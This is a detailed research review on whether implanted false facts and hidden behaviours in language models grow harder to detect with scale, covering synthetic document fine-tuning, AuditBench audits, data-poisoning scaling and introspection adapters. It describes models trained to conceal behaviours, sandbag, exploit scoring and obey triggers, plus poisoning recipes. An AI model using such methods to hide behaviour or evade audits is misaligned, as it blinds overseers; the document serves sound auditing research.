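# Whether implanted facts and behaviours become harder to notice as language models grow

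## Implanted facts and behaviours, and what it means for them to be conspicuous

In research on language models, an implant is a false fact or hidden behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model, knowing exactly what it is. The original model is the model before this training, and the implanted model is the model after it. Much of the literature calls an implanted model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed to carry a known defect. Researchers make such models largely to test audits, in which an auditor tries to discover a model's hidden or unintended behaviour without being told what it is.

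Testing an audit method on an ordinary commercial model doesn't show whether the method works, because nobody knows what it should find. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may be clean or the method may be poor. Researchers who implant a behaviour know what the auditor should find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained it not to confess. A language model acting as an automated investigator questioned each model at length and made ten guesses, and a classifier checked whether any of them matched the implanted behaviour. This was repeated 16 times for each model and each tool. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best added tool,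 which has another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue.

Scores like these mislead if the implant is easier to notice than a real fault would be. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise this worry about implanted facts in terms of salience, the tendency of an implanted model to bring up or represent the implant where it is not relevant. High salience makes the auditor's job artificially easy. Most implanted models have between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and the models that most need auditing are probably larger. If implants become harder to notice as models grow, today's scores overstate how well the methods would work on those larger models, and they understate it if implants become easier to notice.

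### Parameters, activations and logits

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. A "70B" model has 70 billion of them, most of them in large tables (matrices) arranged in a stack of layers. As text passes through the layers, the model computes a long list of intermediate numbers for each token, called activations, which differ with every text. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

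Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. This changes the model's parameters, which changes its activations, logits and, sometimes, what it writes.

### How to make a model hold that cakes bake at 450°F

The usual way to implant a fact is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which another language model writes thousands of documents that treat the fact as true, and researchers train the target model on them. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described the pipeline in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, and Slocum and colleagues built theirs on it. Both groups implanted false baking advice, which is a good example because anyone can see what is wrong with it. Recipes commonly call for an oven at 350°F. In the false version, professional bakers preheat to 450°F, work with frozen butter, and add a quarter cup of vanilla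 extract to the batter along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water.

The process starts with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which all this is standard practice, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A single sentence would leave too much unexplained, such as why the cakes do not burn, and the documents would then give conflicting explanations.

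The researchers extract a handful of key facts from the description. For each fact, a language model lists types of document in which it might naturally appear, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. The model then comes up with specific ideas for each type, such as a textbook chapter on oven calibration for apprentice pastry cooks, and writes several full documents for each idea. Finally, a language model criticises and revises each draft. Wang and colleagues at first credited this revision with a large gain, but then found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, and revision had been correcting the resulting flaws. With the bug fixed, revision brings a modest benefit.

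Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the universe context, which is close to repeating one paragraph 40,000 times. When asked about the implanted fact directly, these models did about as well as models trained on varied documents. They did much worse on tasks where the fact matters only indirectly, such as estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens.

The model is then fine-tuned on synthetic documents, called the insertion data. The standard amount in *Believe It or Not* is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per fact. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating them at about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 nano. To stop the model from talking about the implant everywhere, they also mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Other groups use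 different amounts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), for instance, reports models trained on 10,000 documents per fact, with one pass through the data.

Researchers can implant behaviours in the same way. For half of their models, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which evaluators had observed the behaviour in an assistant called PRISM-4. They later told the model that it was PRISM-4. The other half learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In audits, the investigator caught the document-trained models more easily.

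### Low-rank adapters

Both groups fine-tune with a low-rank adapter, usually abbreviated LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to add to them. Take one of the model's tables of numbers, W, with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Full fine-tuning could alter all 67 million entries. An adapter of rank r instead learns a tall thin table B, with 8,192 rows and r columns, and a short wide one A, with r rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplying them gives a table of the same shape as W, and the implanted model uses

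W′ = W + BA.

At rank 64, a common choice in this work, B and A together hold about 1 million numbers, or 1.6% of the full table. This saves enough memory and computation to make training dozens of implanted models practical. It also restricts the changes that training can make, since every column of BA must be a combination of the same 64 columns of B. Rank 64 still seems ample for many implants. Slocum and colleagues implanted facts even at rank 1, where the correction is a single column times a single row, though they needed ten passes through the documents instead of the one needed at rank 64.

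An auditor who can subtract W from W′ will also find evidence of an adapter, because the difference will have a low rank, which ordinary large-scale training would be unlikely to produce. In the AuditBench models, the difference contains the sum of two adapters, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained one for the behaviour and another for not confessing it.

### Five senses of "conspicuous"

A trace is any measurable sign of an implant that an auditor could find without knowing what the implant is. Traces can appear in five places, and each requires a different kind of access.

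An auditor can most easily check what the model says, since this requires only a chat window. The cake model might bring up 450°F ovens when a user asks about careers in catering, or mention baking when someone asks what it was recently trained on.

An auditor who also has the original model can use model diffing, which means running the same text through both models and studying how their outputs or activations differ. The method is appealing because everything the two models share cancels out. But the auditor needs access to a suitable original, and there may not be one if the unwanted behaviour developed gradually over months of training.

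An auditor without the original model can still examine the implanted model's activations. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations, for example to tell true statements from false ones. Results depend heavily on the probe. Slocum and colleagues found that an ordinary truth probe classified most of their implanted falsehoods as true, while probes whose training data included other implanted facts detected all but the most plausible.

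An implant can be conspicuous in the weights, without running the model. Subtracting the original model's parameters from the altered model's shows which layers changed and by how much. The last sense is spread, meaning how much of the model's other behaviour changed along with the target. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, include models that learned to give risky financial advice and became misaligned well outside finance. An auditor has many more chances to come across a fault that has spread like this than one confined to a single topic such as baking cakes.

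A model can be conspicuous in one of these senses and undetectable in another. Suppose a researcher trains a model to recommend an invented insurer, Harrow Mutual, whenever someone mentions buying a boat, and to deny having any such preference. An auditor holds a thousand conversations with it about tax, homework and holidays, none of which mention a boat, and finds nothing wrong. A colleague with access to the original model runs some football reports through both models, subtracts one set of activations from the other, translates the difference into words, and gets "marine", "premium" and "policy". Now suppose the training of a second model tied the habit to the chat format. This model recommends Harrow Mutual in one conversation out of ten, whatever the subject, so anyone who talks to it for an afternoon will notice. But its activations on plain football reports barely differ from the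 original's, so the colleague finds nothing. Which model is harder to audit depends on whether the auditor can talk to the model, compare its activations with the original's, or both.

Something like the first case happens with real implants. Minder and colleagues averaged the difference in middle-layer activations between each implanted model and its original over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They gave the results to an automated investigator that could also chat with both models. It did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject of the training as investigators with chat alone, and over 30 times better on specific details. For a small model trained on cake baking (Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters), the words that surfaced included "culinary" and "masterful", and the investigator concluded that the training had concerned technical culinary instruction.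 The grading model gave that description 3 out of 5. Implants can therefore be conspicuous to different degrees even in this one sense, since a trace may reveal the general subject of the training but not its details.

### Why size is hard to isolate

There are several problems with the obvious experiment, which is to implant the same fact or behaviour in a small model and a large one and see in which it is easier to detect.

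Published comparisons often change the model family along with the size. Llama, Gemma and Qwen come from different companies, which used different training data and methods, so a gap between a 7B Qwen and a 70B Llama may not be due to size. The 33 implanted models of Minder and colleagues range from 1B to 32B, but the one 32B model carries only false facts, and the risky-advice models are all 7B or 8B. For false facts, only one pair of sizes (Qwen3 at 1.7B and 32B) comes from the same family. AuditBench has the same problem, because its main models are built on a 70B Llama and a second set on a 14B Qwen. A size series, which runs the same experiment on several sizes of one family, would avoid this.

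In a size series, the implanting recipe may still suit some models better than others. Slocum and colleagues developed their version of SDF by trial and error on Llama 3 70B, which then showed the strongest uptake of all the open models they tried. Uptake means how strongly an implanted model holds the fact, or shows the behaviour, when tested for it directly. They acknowledge that Llama 3 70B may be easy to implant, or that they may have fitted the method to it. Adapters raise a subtler version of the problem. A rank-64 adapter has 1.6% as many parameters as a square weight matrix 8,192 wide, but over 6% as many as one 2,048 wide, so keeping the rank constant gives the larger model a proportionally smaller adapter. Whether this affects traces has to be tested, which can't be done with a size series that ignores the difference.

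The most serious confound is uptake, or how well a model learns the implant. Larger models tend to learn implants at least as well as smaller ones. If a 3B model mentioned the implant in 2% of unrelated conversations and a 30B model in 6%, larger models might be more prone to bring up implants, or the 3B model might have only half learned the fact and so have less to reveal. Comparing traces only between models that learned the implant equally well (matched uptake) would separate the two explanations.

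It is difficult to match models of different sizes on how well they absorbed a fact. One could give the 30B model fewer documents until its scores fall to those of the 3B model, but the number of documents directly affects salience, so this replaces one confound with another. One could instead keep the data the same and compare only the facts that both models absorbed equally well, but this would exclude many of the difficult ones. Whether two models appear matched can also depend on the test. Nearly all the models that Slocum and colleagues tested score close to the ceiling on open-ended questions about the implanted fact, so a 3B and a 30B model may score alike there but differ on a harder test, such as reading full descriptions of the true and the false world and choosing the likelier. Unmatched comparisons are still useful because they show what happens when someone applies the same recipe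 to a bigger model, which is how people actually build these test models, but they can't show that size was the reason for any difference.

The evidence is also thinnest on how an implant's traces change with model size. *Believe It or Not* tests six false facts across four open model families from 1B to 72B, but this series measures uptake. The same researchers studied traces mainly at single sizes, counting unprompted mentions of the implant mostly in a 70B Llama and examining activation differences in a 1.7B Qwen.

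The size scale stops at 72B. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so outsiders cannot plot traces against size for them. Slocum and colleagues implanted facts in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, where they knew the order of the models by size but not how large each one was. OpenAI's fine-tuning service would not accept plain documents, so they trained on synthetic conversations, which meant that both the model family and the insertion method changed.

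## How readily models of different sizes take up an implant

In most experiments that compare sizes, larger models take up implants at least as well as smaller ones, which helps anyone who wants to build test models close to the frontier. The advantage varies with the test, the amount of insertion data and how plausible the implant was to the original model.

### Three tests of whether a model holds a fact

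Slocum and colleagues took three of their tests from Wang and colleagues. In the open-ended belief test, the implanted model answers an ordinary question about the subject, and a second language model judges whether the answer fits the false version of the facts or the true one. The multiple-choice test offers one option from each version, such as 450°F and 350°F. In the context comparison, the model reads the full universe contexts of both versions, reasons about them and picks the one it judges more likely to be true. Wang and colleagues call this their most stringent measure. It alerts the model that one account may be fake and lets it reason before answering, and they expect both conditions in realistic uses of SDF.

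All three tests have flaws that can distort comparisons between model sizes. The open-ended test discards ambiguous answers, so a small model that answers half the questions ambiguously and gives the false answer to the rest scores 100%. On two-option multiple choice, a model that guesses scores 50%. The context comparison requires the model to follow two long and often technical descriptions, which a model with 1 billion parameters may do badly regardless of what it learned in training. If scores on the multiple-choice test or the context comparison rise with size, that may be partly because larger models are better at taking tests.

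### From 1 to 72 billion parameters

Slocum and colleagues tested different sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models. Of the six facts they implanted, two were egregiously false, two were subtle technical falsehoods and two were false accounts of recent events. They list a six-fact subset with this same mix, which includes the baking advice, a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, and a claim that Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022.

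Scores on open-ended questions barely changed with model size, because even the small models scored close to the maximum. On the multiple-choice test and the context comparison, larger models chose the false version more often. Results also varied by model family. Gemma 3, and Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode switched off, sometimes scored about 20% lower on these two tests.

Slocum and colleagues developed the recipe on Llama 3 70B, so part of the rise from small to large Llamas may be due to the recipe having been made for the large one. This objection applies less to the Gemma and Qwen results, though settings that suit a 70B Llama may also suit other large models better than small ones.

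OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the most capable family tested, showed the same upward trend, and GPT-4.1 took up the facts especially well. Training on synthetic conversations instead of documents is unlikely to explain its high scores, because in a separate comparison such conversations worked about as well as documents when models were trained on both sides, and less well when they were trained on only the assistant's side.

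Wang and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and repeated their tests on GPT-4o mini and two open 70B models. Across the scales they studied, SDF implanted all but the most implausible facts. The sizes of the commercial models are unknown, so this is better evidence that SDF works on many models than that it works better on larger ones.

### How many documents a fact needs

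Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents about a fact, apparently using Llama 3.3 70B, their default model. Models usually began to take up the fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, they scored high on the open-ended and multiple-choice tests when the fact was a subtle falsehood or a recent event. Scores for egregious facts and scores on the context comparison kept improving up to 40,000 documents.

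A model that sees more documents also trains for longer, and this curve doesn't separate the two effects. At the usual eight documents per update, 40,000 documents take 5,000 updates and 2,000 take only 250. In a further experiment, the researchers held the number of updates fixed by repeating smaller sets of documents. The more plausible facts took hold about as well from a much smaller set, but one egregious fact, about a supposedly widespread habit among programmers of writing "ignore below" comments that reviewers then obey, did not. On open-ended questions, uptake of this fact fell from 80% to 50% when 2,000 documents, each repeated about 20 times, replaced 40,000 different ones. A plausible fact that fails to take hold after a single pass through 2,000 documents therefore probably needs more training, not necessarily more documents.

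*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* varies the number of different facts instead. The researchers trained one model on documents about many false facts, with a tag before each document stating its fact, and then gave the model a tag with a fact it had never seen. Before this training, the model treated such a fact as its own knowledge, without citing the prompt, on 9% of simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. A model can evidently learn to accept false facts in general, including ones that no training document mentioned, although the last 21 percentage points took a hundred times as many facts. The main model had 8 billion parameters and the two others had 7 and 8 billion, so these results can't show whether size matters.

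Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents and the size of the model separately, so their experiments don't show whether a 7B model needs more documents than a 70B model to reach the same uptake. The closest evidence comes from research on data poisoning, discussed below.

### Why gravity is harder to change than a Kansas vote

Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 main facts into four groups. Some concern events after the model's training data ends, so nothing it learned contradicts them. Others are false versions of earlier events, such as the Kansas vote. The subtle falsehoods are technical claims that sound right until someone checks them, and the egregious ones contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. Wang and colleagues left out the subtle group and found that scores on the context comparison fell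 with each less plausible group.

Near the limit, an implant can show up in some tests and not in others. After training on documents about cubic gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem, but picked the correct law when it read both accounts side by side. A researcher who tested that model only on physics problems would conclude that the implant had worked. Slocum and colleagues also challenged their models in other ways, such as warning them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, or having them debate a second model that pointed out contradictions over four turns. Most implants survived, and the failures were mainly among the egregious facts.

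Scores for events after the end of the training data look better than they should. Both groups chose newsworthy real events, which tend to be surprising, and implanted a version in which the surprising thing didn't happen. The model often favoured that version even before the implant training.

The groups are also rough. Wang and colleagues classed the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 as egregiously false, alongside cubic gravity, although most people would find it much easier to believe. Slocum and colleagues tried to measure plausibility directly from the original model. Its ratings of each false fact from 1 to 10 predicted uptake rather poorly. The probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before any implanting was a better predictor, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests. One of those tests is the multiple-choice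 test itself, which slightly favours this measure, but the relationship also held on others.

Plausibility complicates comparisons between model sizes, because a larger model probably contains more knowledge and assigns false options a lower probability before implantation. Egregious facts should therefore become harder to implant as models grow, even if other facts become easier. The size series shows no sign of an overall decline in uptake, but it includes only two egregious facts, too few to rule out a decline for facts of that kind.

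Facts about recent events aren't always the easiest to implant. In the experiments that put facts in the prompt, implanting worked least well for events after the end of the training data. The model had no earlier knowledge of these events and tended to cite the prompt as its source, whereas ordinary SDF would have led it to present the facts as its own knowledge.

### Whether a more capable model would see through the documents

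Uptake might eventually fall with size if larger models became better at recognising fabricated documents. Slocum and colleagues tested this idea by adding a notice to the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. One version of the notice also listed the specific falsehoods. Models easily identified the documents as false when asked directly whether they were trustworthy. Training on them still implanted the facts, and the notices weakened uptake only for egregious falsehoods.

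In another test, the researchers first taught a model about SDF by training it on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' account of the technique, but this made no difference to uptake. It also made little difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Even without any notice, the original Llama 3.3 70B rated many of the documents as highly likely to be machine-written, but it still learned from them.

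Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts the documents better, and does not require the model to accept their claims first. One intervention did prevent the implant. The researchers trained the model on conversations that opened with an instruction stating the false account, labelling it false and telling the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the account as true. They suggest that this training changed how the model role-plays without changing its ordinary answers.

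Longer reasoning also had almost no effect on uptake when Slocum and colleagues had an implanted Qwen3 32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens about whether its knowledge was reliable. Models changed their position partway through their reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that point, and they acknowledge that future training might make models better at questioning their beliefs. These experiments remove some reasons to expect a reversal at larger sizes, but they didn't test models of those sizes.

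### What data poisoning adds

Data poisoning means adding harmful or corrupted examples to a model's training data so that it learns something its developers didn't intend. Security researchers study it as an attack, but they measure much the same thing as researchers who implant facts, since they know which behaviour the examples teach and how many examples there are. The main differences are that poisoned examples usually teach behaviours rather than facts and make up a tiny share of the training data.

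Early results on model size were mixed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes two 2023 experiments by Wan and colleagues on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In the first, the models learned to label negative documents as positive. The smallest model mislabelled 40% of them, and the larger two mislabelled nearly all. In the second, poisoning made the models perform badly on unrelated tasks, and the largest model was the least affected.

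Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each poisoned training set contained 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 carried the unwanted behaviour. The researchers scored each model before and after training, and estimated how the gain depended on the number of parameters, N:

gain = α + β log N

The estimate allows for differences between model series and between poisoning rates. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the behaviour.

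| Behaviour | β after one pass | β after five passes | p-value after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Bias against one politician | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on the score for harmful requests, which runs from 0 to 1. The estimate for insecure code is also positive, but it could plausibly be due to chance.

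Larger versions of Gemma 2 learned less than smaller ones, the reverse of the overall trend. One of eight series might look odd by chance, so Bowen and colleagues corrected for having singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results. After five passes, they put the probability of a real reversal at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political bias, but only 64% for insecure code. The cause may be distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the upward trend for insecure code also becomes statistically significant from the second pass on. Slocum and colleagues saw no such reversal in Gemma 3, but they were implanting facts rather than behaviours.

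The commercial models in the same study don't fit a simple upward trend. GPT-4 and GPT-4o took up the political bias almost completely, but most of the GPT models didn't learn to write insecure code, and the one that learned it to a moderate degree was GPT-4o mini. Uptake depended heavily on the kind of implant, even in frontier models of that time.

Bowen and colleagues also suggest that hidden behaviours like the insecure code may be easier to insert into larger models but harder to detect and remove. Their own results support only the claim about insertion, and they call that evidence inconclusive. They tested models with prompts meant to elicit a behaviour they already knew about, which measures uptake, not how easily an auditor who didn't know which prompts to try would detect it. For detection and removal, they rely on earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which safety training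 was less effective at removing such behaviour from larger models. That finding concerns only removal, and a behaviour that is hard to remove may still be easy to detect.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models received proportionally more ordinary text, at 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also tried half and double that amount. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

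The researchers saw no successful poisoning with 100 documents, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The behaviour also appeared at similar stages of training across model sizes. When they fine-tuned an 8B Llama with a different hidden behaviour, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of ordinary data had little effect.

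### Whether larger models learn more from each example

The usual explanation for better uptake in larger models is that they are more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each example. Slocum and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and Bowen and colleagues as one possibility. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that larger models learn more from the same amount of text in ordinary language-model training, which supports this explanation, but the evidence for implants is indirect.

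Bowen and colleagues raise the alternative possibility that safety training is easier to remove from larger models. That could explain why these models answer more harmful requests after poisoning, but not why they accept that cakes bake at 450°F. The scoring is also a problem, because the harmful-requests score gives more credit for specific and convincing answers. A capable model can therefore score higher than a weak one when both are equally willing to answer. Subtracting the score from before training doesn't fix this, because a model that refuses scores close to zero however capable it is.

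The results over successive passes are also ambiguous. For harmful requests, the larger models' advantage had reached 0.062 by the second pass and was still 0.063 after the fifth. If smaller models only needed more repetitions, they should have started catching up. But Bowen and colleagues steadily shrank the updates to zero over the run, so the later updates may have been too small for the smaller models to catch up.

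Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant across model sizes, which suggests that a 13B model learned roughly as much from each document as a 600M one. This is hard to reconcile with larger models being more sample-efficient. Larger models might have learned more from each document while greater dilution in ordinary text cancelled the gain, but halving or doubling the ordinary text at a fixed model size barely changed the result, so dilution seems to have had little effect. Size might still matter for implants more complicated than producing gibberish, such as a detailed false account of how to bake. The experiments could also have missed a moderate difference, such as 120 documents needed at one size and 240 at another.

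Repeating the document curve at several sizes of one model family would test this for facts. If larger models do need fewer documents for the same uptake, researchers could use less insertion data when they build test models near the frontier. That would probably make the implants less conspicuous, since Slocum and colleagues found that cutting the documents from 40,000 to 8,000 greatly reduced salience, though it also reduced uptake somewhat.

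## What an implanted model says unprompted and when asked

The uptake tests use direct questions about the implant, which an auditor can't write without already knowing what it is. An auditor with only a chat window can find the implant only if the model brings it up while discussing something else, or gives a useful answer to a general question about itself. The first depends on behavioural salience, which is how prominent the implant is in what the model writes rather than in its activations. The second depends on self-report, which is the model's description of how it behaves or what it has learned.

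An implanted model can say the same words unprompted as it does when asked about its training. For example, a model trained on 40,000 documents about cake baking may mention ovens in reply to almost any vague question, including one about its training. That answer looks like self-report, but the model might have mentioned ovens just as readily if the auditor had asked for an interesting topic. A model can also have a habit that appears only after a rare trigger, and so never comes up in ordinary conversation, yet describe it correctly when asked.

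### How an ALS drug gets into a novel

Slocum and colleagues asked questions related to the implant to varying degrees and counted how often the model mentioned it unprompted. One of their implants concerns Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the real drug amid controversy, and it later came off the market. In the implanted version, the drug did very well in trials and the FDA approved it unanimously.

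Closely related questions come from the same field as the implant, such as how the FDA assesses drugs for rare neurological diseases. Even a model with no implant might reasonably mention Relyvrio here. Distantly related questions share only a broad area with the implant. For example, when asked what to consider before starting a career in healthcare policy, the implanted model used Relyvrio as its example of a complicated health issue. The remaining questions are unrelated to the implant but contain words chosen to trigger it. When asked how to make committee votes emotionally moving in a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model suggested including a doctor whose sister had died of ALS and who was now reviewing the Relyvrio results.

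The test counts any reference to the drug or the committee's vote as a mention, whether the model gives the false account or the true one. So it measures how often the topic comes up, not whether the model treats the implanted claim as true. Models trained only on synthetic documents mentioned the topic much more often than the original model did, but when the question was distantly related they still mentioned it only sometimes. Mixing in web text and tagging the documents lowered these rates, but even with the final recipe they stayed somewhat above the original model's.

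A single mention of Relyvrio would probably not make an auditor suspicious, since the drug is a reasonable example to give someone interested in healthcare policy. The auditor would have to notice the drug recurring across conversations about careers, novels and regulation, or compare the answers with the original model's.

### Asking a model what it learned

Slocum and colleagues also told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information, and asked them to identify it. For some facts, models trained on synthetic documents alone could do so. The Relyvrio model replied that it was hard to say without details, then listed areas where errors are common, starting with new medical research and giving Relyvrio as an example. Models usually struggled to identify the implant from a single question, but did better when a second language model, which hadn't been told the subject either,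 helped them over four turns.

The researchers then changed the question to describe the recent training as being on true information, and models mentioned the implant about as often as before. If their answers had drawn on an internal record that the claim was false, they should have mentioned it more often when asked for false information. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the answers come from salience, because training has made the topic likely to come up whether the question asks for true or false information.

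The model may still have information about the claim's falsity, but these answers don't seem to use it. Both questions mention recent training, so the answers also don't rule out that the model can tell which topic it was recently trained on. To test that, researchers could ask for a topic without mentioning training. If Relyvrio came up just as often, salience would be enough to explain the answers.

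The same experiments show that a model can hold an implanted fact without being able to report having learned it. With both the web text and the tag, models almost entirely lost the ability to identify the implanted fact, but they still gave the false version when asked directly about the subject.

### Why "surprising beliefs" is too good a question

Slocum and colleagues found it more effective to ask the model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs. Models often responded by describing the implant, probably because words expressing surprise appear much more often in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. A language model writing about bakers who preheat to 450°F tends to describe the practice as unexpected. Training on thousands of such documents links the topic to words of surprise, so a question containing the word "surprising" leads the model to mention it.

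A fault that developed during ordinary training wouldn't come from such documents, so an auditor who relied on this question would do well on test models and probably badly on real ones. Slocum and colleagues advise researchers who build test models to check for shortcuts like this, and to make sure the model writing the documents doesn't describe the facts as surprising. The problem also affects comparisons between model sizes. If large models learn the link between a word and a topic more readily than small ones, their implants would seem more conspicuous for a reason that has little to do with real faults.

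### Training a model to describe its own behaviour

Self-report can also be trained. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, start with an original model, M, and fine-tune many copies of it, each with a different known behaviour. One copy refers to tidal pools whatever the subject, another adds errors when asked to fix spelling, and another plays down fire risks. Each behaviour is stored in its own low-rank adapter, Δᵢ. The researchers then train a single further adapter, A, on all the copies together, so that each copy answers general questions about itself by describing its own behaviour. This is the introspection adapter. Training minimises

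L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)],

where x is a question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y is a correct description of that copy's behaviour. Only A changes during this stage. Since the same question must produce "tidal pools" from one copy and "fire risks" from another, A can't succeed by learning one fixed answer and has to make use of whatever differs between the copies.

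The full set contains 682 implanted models in eight categories, though most experiments use only some of them. For most categories, the researchers produced the training conversations by instructing a model to show the behaviour and keeping the responses that did. To try to remove giveaways, they also rewrote responses that openly stated the rule when a model was meant to follow a simple one, such as always choosing the cheapest home.

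For their main adapters, they added a second training stage to discourage invented reports. They collected the adapter's reports on models left out of the first stage, had a language model score them from 1 to 10, and trained the adapter to prefer reports that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least two points lower.

### From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Shenoy and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters, using five of the categories and only the first training stage. They measured the verbalisation rate, which they define as the proportion of responses to a fixed set of direct questions in which the model explicitly describes its learned behaviour. The behaviours tested came from the same categories as those used to train the adapter but were not among them.

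With the adapter, the rate at which models disclosed their behaviour when asked directly rose from 37.7% at 0.6B parameters to 77.3% at 14B. Without it, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

Part of the increase may come from differences in how well the models learned the behaviours. The behaviours took hold to very different degrees, and the researchers report how often models showed them only for the 14B Qwen and the 70B Llama, not for the two smaller Qwen models. Larger models are also better at putting a description into words, regardless of what information they have about themselves.

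Lucky guesses may contribute too. A report counts as correct if it names the same general type of behaviour, so "I sandbag on math problems" is accepted for a model that sandbags (deliberately underperforms) only on number theory. The quirk and backdoor categories also share many behaviours, so some tested behaviours may have appeared in training in another form, unless the researchers held out matching behaviours from both categories. The unaided rate doesn't control for lucky guesses, because a model without the adapter hasn't learned what typical answers look like. A better control would compare each model's reports with the behaviour of another model chosen at random.

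Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out information the model already has. On the 14B model, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on every layer, even though an adapter that small has little room to store descriptions of hundreds of behaviours. Adding one fixed vector at a single layer also more than doubled the unaided rate.

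They also looked inside a 14B model that had learned to add safety warnings to every sentence. When they translated its intermediate activations into words, terms related to the habit appeared even without the introspection adapter, but faded before the last layers. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the terms might reflect only the salience of warnings to a model that is partway to writing one.

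### What the adapter finds in a 70B model

Most of the other experiments use Llama 3.3 70B, the same original model as the main AuditBench set. The researchers tried the adapter on four groups of models made by methods quite different from those used to train it.

| Models | Result with the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 AuditBench models | Investigator succeeds in 59% of runs | 53% with the next-best tool |
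| 9 models that comply with harmful requests written in cipher | Behaviour among five guesses in 57.8% of runs | None given |
| 1 model with 52 habits that exploit its scoring system | 16 habits admitted over 100 questions | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models that sandbag | Sandbagging claimed in 33.0% of responses | 15.8% for AuditBench models |

The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. Its lead over other tools may be smaller than the table shows, because Sheshadri and colleagues got 58.0% with their best tool in their own runs.

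The reports tended to identify symptoms and miss their causes. The cipher models sometimes said that they complied with harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher. The model that exploited its scoring system admitted many individual habits, but never said that it was trying to get a high score. The sandbagging models claimed to answer some type of question wrongly unless given a password. They did not actually do this, but sandbagging took that form in the adapter's training data.

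False reports are a serious problem because the adapter often makes a model claim a behaviour from the training set when it has none of them, especially when the adapter is applied to M itself. If one model in ten sandbags, and an auditor reads a single response in which a model says it does, the probability that the model really sandbags rises from 10% to only about 19% at the rates in the table. More responses would help, but perhaps not much, since a model may repeat the same mistake. Shenoy and colleagues also had no benign 70B model as a control.

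The adapter works much less well on faults that were already in the original model. The researchers tested this by treating each of two AuditBench models as the original and building a new introspection adapter on top of it. The models reported their hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour had been added after the adapter was trained. Without an adapter, neither model reported its behaviour. A fault that arose during a frontier model's main training would already be in the original model, so a developer looking for it would face the harder case.

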